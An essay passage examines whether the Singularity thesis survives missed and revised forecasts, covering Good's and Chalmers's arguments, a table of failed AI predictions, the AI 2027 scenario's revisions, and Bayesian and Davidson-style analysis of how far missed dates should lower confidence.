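# Whether the Singularity thesis survives delayed and hype-inflated AI progress

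## What does the Singularity thesis claim, and which of its claims carry a date?

The Singularity thesis is the claim that AI systems able to improve AI will cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven progress in AI keeps accelerating and takes machines far beyond the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The name spread later, largely through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or the usual laws stop working.

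Many defenders of the thesis have also predicted when the explosion would happen, with dates ranging from 1978 to 2045. Whether the passing of one of the earlier dates refutes the thesis depends on what the forecaster predicted for that date.

### Good's argument

Good had tried out the idea three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the money, and reach a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it.

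Good's 1965 version is more tightly argued. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

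Good knew that his argument left a gap between a machine as intelligent as a person and one far more intelligent. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, since making people in the usual way is easier. Good answered that anyone who could build such a machine could, fairly probably, build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the doubling, which is a guess about how close together human-level and superhuman machines are. Later versions of the argument all need a similar guess.

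The loop Good described is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more with building the next ones. People can stay involved in this process. For example, a software team that uses its coding assistant to help write a better one is running a slow version of the loop.

A loop like this need not produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21 percent above their starting level. If every generation gains 10 percent instead, the 49th improvement takes them past a hundred times that level. At one generation a year, this would take about half a century, with intelligence growing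 by the same percentage every year. For that annual rate to rise, either the gains must grow or the generations must come faster.

Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with arguing in 1985 that computing speed would double at ever shorter intervals once human-level AIs took over processor design. If speed is doubling every two years when they take over, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the same amount of design work in one year for the second doubling and in six months for the third. At that rate, an infinite series of doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out an infinite series, but the process might still go far beyond human capacity before it reached a physical limit.

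### One word, three ideas

"The Singularity" also has two other common meanings, and a date quoted for it may belong to either of them.

One claim is that technological change in general accelerates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil argues that engineers use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which adds a second layer of exponential growth. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, he says, and a new one takes over. As evidence, he charts 49 calculators and computers, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

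None of that requires a machine that designs machines. Kurzweil traces the trend back to the calculating devices of the 1890 US census, and it would count as accelerating change even if people did all the inventing. He also includes Good's loop, and in *A singularity q + a* (2005) he expects machine intelligence to gain access to its own design and improve itself in ever quicker cycles. But his Singularity is broader than the loop. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines it as the merger of human thought with technology, during growth so steep that it looks vertical but remains mathematically finite. An intelligence explosion could happen without that merger. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) still defines the Singularity by the merger, with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud extending the brain, and calls the word "Singularity" a metaphor.

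The other meaning is a loss of foresight. For Vinge, the Singularity is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had felt it first, when they found a point in the future past which they could not extrapolate. The cause he named was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could come about in four ways: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. Without that cause, little in this meaning is specific to AI, because wars and revolutions also keep people from foreseeing what comes next. Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge about the loss of foresight and thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

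Chalmers treats Good's explosion as the core sense of the word. The Singularity thesis concerns that sense alone.

### Premises, defeaters and loose clocks

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejects the thesis to have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

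1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to brain emulation (the brain is a machine, and people will learn to simulate it closely) and to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that engineers can keep improving most methods of building AI, including machine learning. The third repeats Good's reasoning and rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption. Critics have also attacked it, including David Thorstad, who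 thinks the growth assumptions behind the idea are scientifically implausible (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2022).

Chalmers's qualifier "absent defeaters" covers only things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a decision to ban the research, or lack of interest. If cleverer machines turned out to be no better at designing machines, that would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater. A ten-year halt imposed by governments would therefore leave the argument intact, but ten years of capable AI researchers making no progress would weaken it. Chalmers admits that shortages of resources could either count as defeaters or make the premise false.

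He also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as skill at programming, and other abilities that rise with it. "AI able to do AI research" therefore describes the trigger better than "AI equal to a human in everything", because a system could be excellent at building AI and poor at much else.

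Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, but says the precise values are not too important.

### Three claims, one of them dated

Most statements of the thesis bundle together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The conditional claim: AI able to do AI research would trigger an intelligence explosion.
- The onset claim: this will happen by some stated date.
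- The speed claim: once under way, the explosion would take years, months or less.

An engineer might warn in 1990 that if the dam above a town bursts, the town will flood, that the dam will burst by 2000, and that the water will arrive within an hour of the burst. If the dam is still standing in 2001, the engineer was wrong about the date, but the claims about the flood and the water's speed are untested. In the same way, a missed date for the Singularity contradicts the onset claim but not the conditional or speed claims. It may still be a reason to trust those two claims less, since an engineer who misjudged the dam may also have misjudged the river, but how much less is a question about probability rather than logic.

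The four main authors accept some form of the conditional claim, which Chalmers qualifies with his clause about defeaters. They differ a good deal on the other two claims.

| Author | Onset | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A guess of 1978, made in 1962; in 1965, "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | No duration; in 1962 he expected "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine |
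| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | A post-human era perhaps a month or two later, or a day or two |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by the end of the 2020s; the Singularity in 2045 | About fifteen years from one to the other |
| Chalmers | Human-level AI within centuries, and more likely than not before 2100 | Decades for each further step, though he finds "within years" reasonable |

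The dates in the middle column do not all refer to the same event. Good and Vinge predicted when the first superhuman intelligence would arrive, with runaway improvement to follow. Kurzweil's 2045 comes long after he expects machines to match people. He chose it based on computing power, estimating that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reasonably asks why that ratio should mark any particular event, when the changes he forecasts for the early 2030s already look disruptive enough. If an intelligence explosion began in 2032, the thesis would be right even though Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was wrong.

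The forecasters also differed in their confidence. Good offered 1978 "for what it is worth" and conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In his 1965 forecast he gave a probability of more than one half, which one failure cannot strictly refute. Vinge said only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside his range of dates. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers cites for a 1996 forecast of a Singularity by 2021, later stopped endorsing both the date and the hardware extrapolation behind it.

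Some authors keep the claims separate. Muehlhauser (2012) lists a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 separately from a good chance that an explosion would follow. Thorstad, by contrast, includes speed in the definition. In the hypothesis he argues against, self-improving systems *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, so reaching that level slowly would not count.

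Chalmers insists on a time frame because the thesis is hard to deny without one. The economist Robin Hanson told him that anyone extending historical trends should expect vastly greater mental capacity within centuries. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the trends are too slow. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the gap between a mouse and a human. Economic and cultural growth might do more, but he saw little reason to think it could close that gap within centuries. Hanson's *When Is “Soon”?* adds that "soon" means little until one says what else is happening over the same period. A world in which everything speeds up together differs from one in which a single machine outgrows everything around it in a weekend, even if both reach the same level in the same year.

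Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity were never going to come. Computer hardware would become very powerful but stop improving in the early 2000s, because people had failed to automate the design work needed for each new generation of chips. Such a stall would count against the thesis more than a missed date, since it would suggest that machines cannot take over the design of machines and that Good's loop never starts.

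## Has AI really arrived later than forecast?

Most complaints that AI is behind schedule go back to a few famous predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, wrote that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon went further in 1965, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that the problem of creating AI would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person between 1973 and 1978, though Minsky said he was misquoted.

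Later forecasters were more methodical. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then asked when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same approach in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. This history comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting paper by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

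One date in the table below, Friday, 13 November 2026, comes from a forecast about population, not AI. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on that day. Li, Gao and colleagues recalled the forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a month before that date.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
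|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1968 | At least 28 years late |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026 | Date passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive |
| Good | 1962 | First ultraintelligent machine | 1978 | Missed |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Missed |
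| Good | 1965 | First ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | Problem of AI largely solved | Within a generation | Missed |
| Minsky, as reported | 1970 | Average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Not before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
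| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| Legg | About 2000 | Human-level AI | Late 2020s | Open |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity, in his wider sense | 2045 | Open |

Every AI date in the table that has come due was too early, and Good's 1978 was too early by nearly half a century. The predicted events have not happened yet, so any date that has passed must have been too early. Someone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would take until 2200 may turn out to be more wrong than Simon was, but nobody can measure that error until human-level AI exists. To find forecasts that were too late, one has to look at milestones that AI has already passed.

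The AI Futures Project thinks the brain-based method has a surprisingly good track record, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did better than their contemporaries probably would have. That is fair to Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates looked eccentric in 2000 but no longer do. However, the dates they predicted have not yet arrived, and Moravec's two forecasts using the method, made eleven years apart, differed by thirty years.

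### The population singularity

Von Foerster's curve is a hyperbola in which the population is inversely proportional to the time left before the final date, so the population doubles each time the time left halves. There were about 3 billion people in 1960, with 67 years to go, so the curve gives 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. The doublings keep getting closer together, and infinitely many occur before the final date. Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity.

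The curve had fitted two millennia of data, but it stopped fitting the real population well before 2026. The population passed 6 billion in 1999, only six years later than the curve predicted. But the annual growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, within a few years of the forecast's publication, and it has fallen since because people began having fewer children.

Good and Simon guessed when something would begin, and it had not begun by 1978 or 1985. Von Foerster and his colleagues missed their date for a different reason. They were projecting a process already under way, and their rule for how it would continue failed. Their case matters here because, as Li and colleagues observe, the same kind of growth has come back as a hypothesis about software. Some current models of an intelligence explosion also reach infinity on a definite date.

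### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked beyond the famous cases. From a database of 257 predictions about AI, they selected the 95 that gave a date for the arrival of human-level machines, then compared how far in the future each person had placed it.

Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish expert predictions from those of amateurs or from predictions that had already failed.

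A date about twenty years off is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that the forecaster won't have to answer for it soon. If people give that answer in every decade, it carries little information about when AI will come, though the latest people to give it could still be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right, with no more insight than the people who said it in 1970. The database leaves out anyone who never named a date, and a researcher who thought AI was centuries away had little reason to name one.

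A less charitable theory is that people predict technology will arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks says the two matched for each of them. The idea became known as the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall at the latest date the predictor could live to see.

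Maes had only a handful of colleagues as evidence. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a much larger group by comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. If the law held, the dates would cluster near the end of the predictors' lives, but many fell well before that point and many well after it. The names in the table are just as scattered. Simon was 69 in 1985, which fits the law, but Minsky was only 51 in 1978, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. The weaker claim that people tend to name dates within their own lifetimes is harder to dismiss, but it is also less interesting, because any forty-year-old who looks twenty years ahead will fit it.

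### Forecasts that were too slow

Some AI milestones have arrived earlier than forecast and others later. In recent years, many of the largest errors have been forecasts that set the date too late.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several AI tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students, they expected the best system to solve about 13 percent by mid-2022, and it solved 50 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, they expected 57 percent, and the best score was about 68 percent.

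Eli Lifland, a prizewinning forecaster who now works with Kokotajlo, wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". He moved his median date for transformative AI, the date by which he thought it as likely as not to have arrived, from about 2060 to about 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sets out both men's records in full. Kokotajlo, now well known for short timelines, gave odds in 2018 that imply a median of roughly 2070. His median was 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

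Elaborate models produced forecasts that were too late, just as individual judgment had. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040 with his chosen settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with updated inputs gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

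In mathematics, opinions about AI went out of date within months. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, said in January 2026 that the models were at about the level of contest problems. In *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the newsletter writer Alberto (2026) considers the remark obsolete by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Litt was describing the present rather than making a forecast, but his remark suggests how little warning there was of this advance.

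On 6 October OpenAI announced that its agents had solved 372 long-standing maths problems within weeks, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by its public models. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company had set them 4,000 problems, so they failed on about nine in ten. OpenAI did not say which. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was still unsolved at that point. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic solved it on 20 November, working with the company's internal models.

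djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. Of the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, 32 were resolved within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 put together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1968. On a generous reading, this could be said to have happened in 1996, when an automated prover at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A stricter reading might not count the prediction as fulfilled until the Erdős result in May 2026, which OpenAI called the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to its field. That was 58 years later than Simon and Newell forecast, but sooner than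 almost any specialist would have guessed at the start of 2026.

AI also improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70 percent with the standard one. These scores are weaker evidence about forecasters than the MATH scores are, because the test didn't come with a set of predictions to compare them with.

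Forecasters have also been too optimistic about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey of predictions for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the actual score was 81 percent. But they underestimated the combined revenues of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

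### The moving dates of AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast has moved both earlier and later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company fully automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo, its lead author, had some credibility from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year sketch of the future he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that someone who missed the date on that sketch could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

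The title of AI 2027 gave many people the wrong idea of its authors' forecasts. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late possibilities. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually everything was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his prediction of the end of the world. The AI Futures Project objected that several of them had exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI moved later by two to three years, and Lifland's by about four.

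The authors have forecast several different milestones, and a date for one of them cannot replace a date for another.

| Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, the coding milestone used in April 2025 | No separate figure | 2030 (April 2025) |
| Automated Coder: a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Late 2029 (January 2026); mid-2028 (April 2026) | Early 2032 (January 2026); mid-2030 (April 2026) |
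| Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it | End of 2028 (August 2026); 2027 (November 2026) | About 2030 (before November 2026); 2027 (November 2026) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 (April 2025); December 2030 (January 2026); about mid-2029 (April 2026) | 2031 (April 2025); January 2035 (January 2026); about mid-2033 (April 2026) |

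The delay of December 2025 owed less to events than the headlines implied. The authors say that improvements to the model changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did. Mainly, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do the whole job alone. (Lifland had never fully trusted the old model. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when he was saying 2030.)

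By spring, however, Kokotajlo had moved his date for an Automated Coder earlier by more than a year, and Lifland had moved his by about a year and a half, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both now thought the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

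The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed things down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. They were surprised by the size of the AI speed-up, which they had revised downward a year earlier. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

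Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the evidence behind the revision is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts of it, and quotes a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much".

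### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to check as their dates passed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. The average over categories was about 0.65, a rate at which a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as coding agents catching on before general-purpose assistants, were on pace.

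The results behind the average vary considerably. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model managed 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, a little above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion roughly four months late. Progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was almost exactly on schedule when measured against the trajectory the forecast's model actually implied, but a third slower than scheduled when measured against the one first graphed by mistake. A different way of averaging raises the overall score to 0.75 or 0.84. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the list of predictions and results so that others could redo the assessment.

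When the group graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026, it estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. The shortfalls this time were political and social. China's government had not combined its AI companies into a single effort, and the results of one survey used to track how much AI mattered to the public had barely changed. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This estimate covers one quantity at one company, so it can't simply replace the earlier averages.

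Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He looks at the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can finish with 80 percent reliability. On real work, the length was about nine minutes at Google and, after he allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, about sixteen at OpenAI. He calculates that the original scenario overstated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. Some gap was to be expected because METR times its test tasks with generally skilled programmers. The scenario's writers knew that a specialist doing familiar work can be up to ten times faster, but a hundredfold gap is much larger. If task lengths doubled every four months, that gap would amount to a lag of more than two years, and Naam finds that at OpenAI task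 lengths have grown far more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

Both assessments could be right. A laboratory may get much faster by giving AI very many short tasks, long before it can leave AI alone with a project for a month. Whether *AI 2027* is on schedule therefore depends on whether we measure the laboratory's speed or how long AI can work alone.

Other forecasts for 2027 are nearly due. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by that year. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade away) and the rest undecided. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 percent.

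### What came late and what came early

The late milestones are mostly broad ones. Machines that can do any human work are more than forty years overdue by Simon's forecast, and AI that can work alone for long stretches in an ordinary workplace is behind even the 2025 forecasts. Changes that depend on institutions and public attention have also tended to come later than predicted. The main exception is AI companies' revenue, which has exceeded most predictions.

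AI has mostly beaten forecasts on tasks with answers that someone can check, such as exam questions and mathematical proofs. This is probably largely because developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, since its answers are checkable but scores in 2025 still came in below forecast. The direction of the error also depends on when the forecast was made. People writing before 1990 usually expected too much too soon, while many of those writing between 2018 and 2022 expected too little.

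The Singularity thesis depends on AI becoming skilled at AI research, where some work can be checked quickly and some can't. A programmer can test code in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth running. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the automation of coding to a later date, and eleven months later it moved its forecast for the automation of AI research as a whole to an earlier one.

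## How far should a missed date lower confidence in the thesis?

Good's date of 1978 and Moravec's date of 2010 passed without a machine as intelligent as a person, let alone an intelligence explosion. Anyone who took those dates seriously should now be less sure that an explosion will ever happen. How much less depends on how likely the explosion was to have happened by then if it was ever going to happen. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the reduction.

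Suppose an explosion eventually happens in 100 of 200 possible histories of the world, so confidence starts at 50 percent. In 40 of those 100, it happens by a date that has now passed. Nobody has seen an explosion, which rules out those 40. Of the 160 histories that remain, 60 still have an explosion ahead, so confidence falls to 37.5 percent. If only 10 of the 100 explosions were due by the date, 90 of the remaining 190 histories have one ahead, and confidence falls to about 47 percent. If 90 were due, it falls to about 9 percent.

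A missed date therefore lowers confidence in the thesis far more when the prediction was confident than when it was vague. A vague prediction does less damage because it was less informative to begin with. Someone who gave a 10 percent chance of an explosion by 2000 had told people almost nothing about what to expect that year.

A missed date also lowers confidence mostly in early arrival. Suppose the 100 explosions in the first example divide equally between an early version of the thesis, in which 40 of the 50 come by the date, and a late version, in which none do. After the miss, confidence in the early version drops from 25 percent to 6 percent, and confidence in the late version rises from 25 percent to 31 percent. So a forecaster who responds to a missed date by naming a later one is roughly following the arithmetic, provided they also lower their overall confidence in the thesis.

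### Narrow forecasts and repeated misses

The LessWrong forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011) calculates how much confidence that AI is possible should fall as years pass without it. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure, and thinks AI equally likely to arrive in any year from 2000 to 2100, should still be 82 percent sure if it hasn't arrived by 2050, and about 73 percent sure if it hasn't by 2070. Someone equally confident at the start who expects it around 2050, give or take ten years, should also be 82 percent sure in 2050, but only 17 percent sure by 2070 and about 1 percent sure by 2080.

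*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes how, in searches generally, the chance of success on the next try can rise while the chance of ever succeeding falls. With the even spread, the chance of AI arriving in the coming year rises from 0.9 percent in 2000 to 4.7 percent in 2090, while the chance of it arriving at all falls to 47 percent. A forecaster can therefore reasonably say that AI has never been closer and still be less sure that it will come. This combination is reasonable only if the forecaster has a final date in mind.

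Applying the full penalty for each failed forecaster would be a mistake. If each miss cut the odds by 40 percent, three independent misses would lower confidence from 50 percent to 18. But Muehlhauser (2016) examined a collection of AI forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. When forecasters make the same mistake for the same reasons, their misses together provide little more evidence than one miss would.

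A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI gives a better idea of what the field as a whole expected. According to Muehlhauser, 42 percent thought machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. Their absence fifty years later should lower confidence in the thesis substantially, but it hardly refutes it. If we treat the 42 percent as a probability, someone who was 50 percent sure in 1972 that such machines would ever exist should have been about 30 percent sure by 2022, given only that none had appeared.

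### Seventy years of failure

A forecaster with no final date in mind needs a different model. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson uses AGI to mean programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

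He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If p is the chance one would have given the first trial, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

1 / (1/p + n)

This is the simplest case of his formula. The full version divides n by a number v, which measures how firmly one held the original estimate. If that estimate was 1 in 100, fifty failures lower it to 1 in 150 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 105 when v is 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the seventy years from 1956 to 2026 have the following effect.

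| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 41% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 7% |

The top row is Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It is a poor starting point here because, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, it would have given the field's founders a 91 percent probability of AGI within ten years. Davidson prefers first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. He bases these on rough comparisons, such as how long other ambitious research fields took to reach their goals (a median of 75 years across eleven successes), and calls all his arguments for the range fairly weak.

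In Davidson's model, decades of failure to build AGI can't by themselves justify giving it almost no chance of arriving soon, although people who hold that view often cite them. A chance that low now requires a very low chance at the start. The failure should lower confidence much more for people who began as optimists. Suppose two people each began with a 20 percent suspicion that AGI is impossible. One thought that AGI, if possible, had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year, and the other thought the chance was 1 in 20. By 2020, the first person should have raised that suspicion to only 23 percent, and the second to 52 percent.

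### Counting years or counting effort

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives a year in which a handful of people work on a problem the same weight as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, and as a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far.

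At the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent when he counted researcher-years and 15 percent when he counted computing. After n failed trials, the chance of success in the next m trials is about m / (1/p + n + m), where p is the chance of success on the first trial. Counting calendar years, there had been 64 failures and 16 trials remained, so with p at 1 in 300 the chance is 16/380, or about 4 percent. For the researcher-year estimate, Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, against 4.3 percent for American research in general, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. That raises the number of failures to about 160 and the number of remaining trials to about 40, which gives 40/500, or 8 percent.

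Counting effort makes past failure look worse and the near future more promising, and when p is small the second effect is larger. Counting computing gives an even higher figure because computing was growing faster than effort. Davidson also gave weight to starting the computing count only when machines neared the power of the brain, which excludes most of the earlier failures.

None of these figures is a good forecast for someone reading the news in December 2026. The person in isolation learns each year only that AGI has not arrived, so this year's wave of mathematical proofs would not change their estimate. Davidson lists as a weakness that the framework leaves out how close AI is to the goal. His model also covers only the arrival of AGI, not whether an explosion would follow.

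### The charge that nothing could refute it

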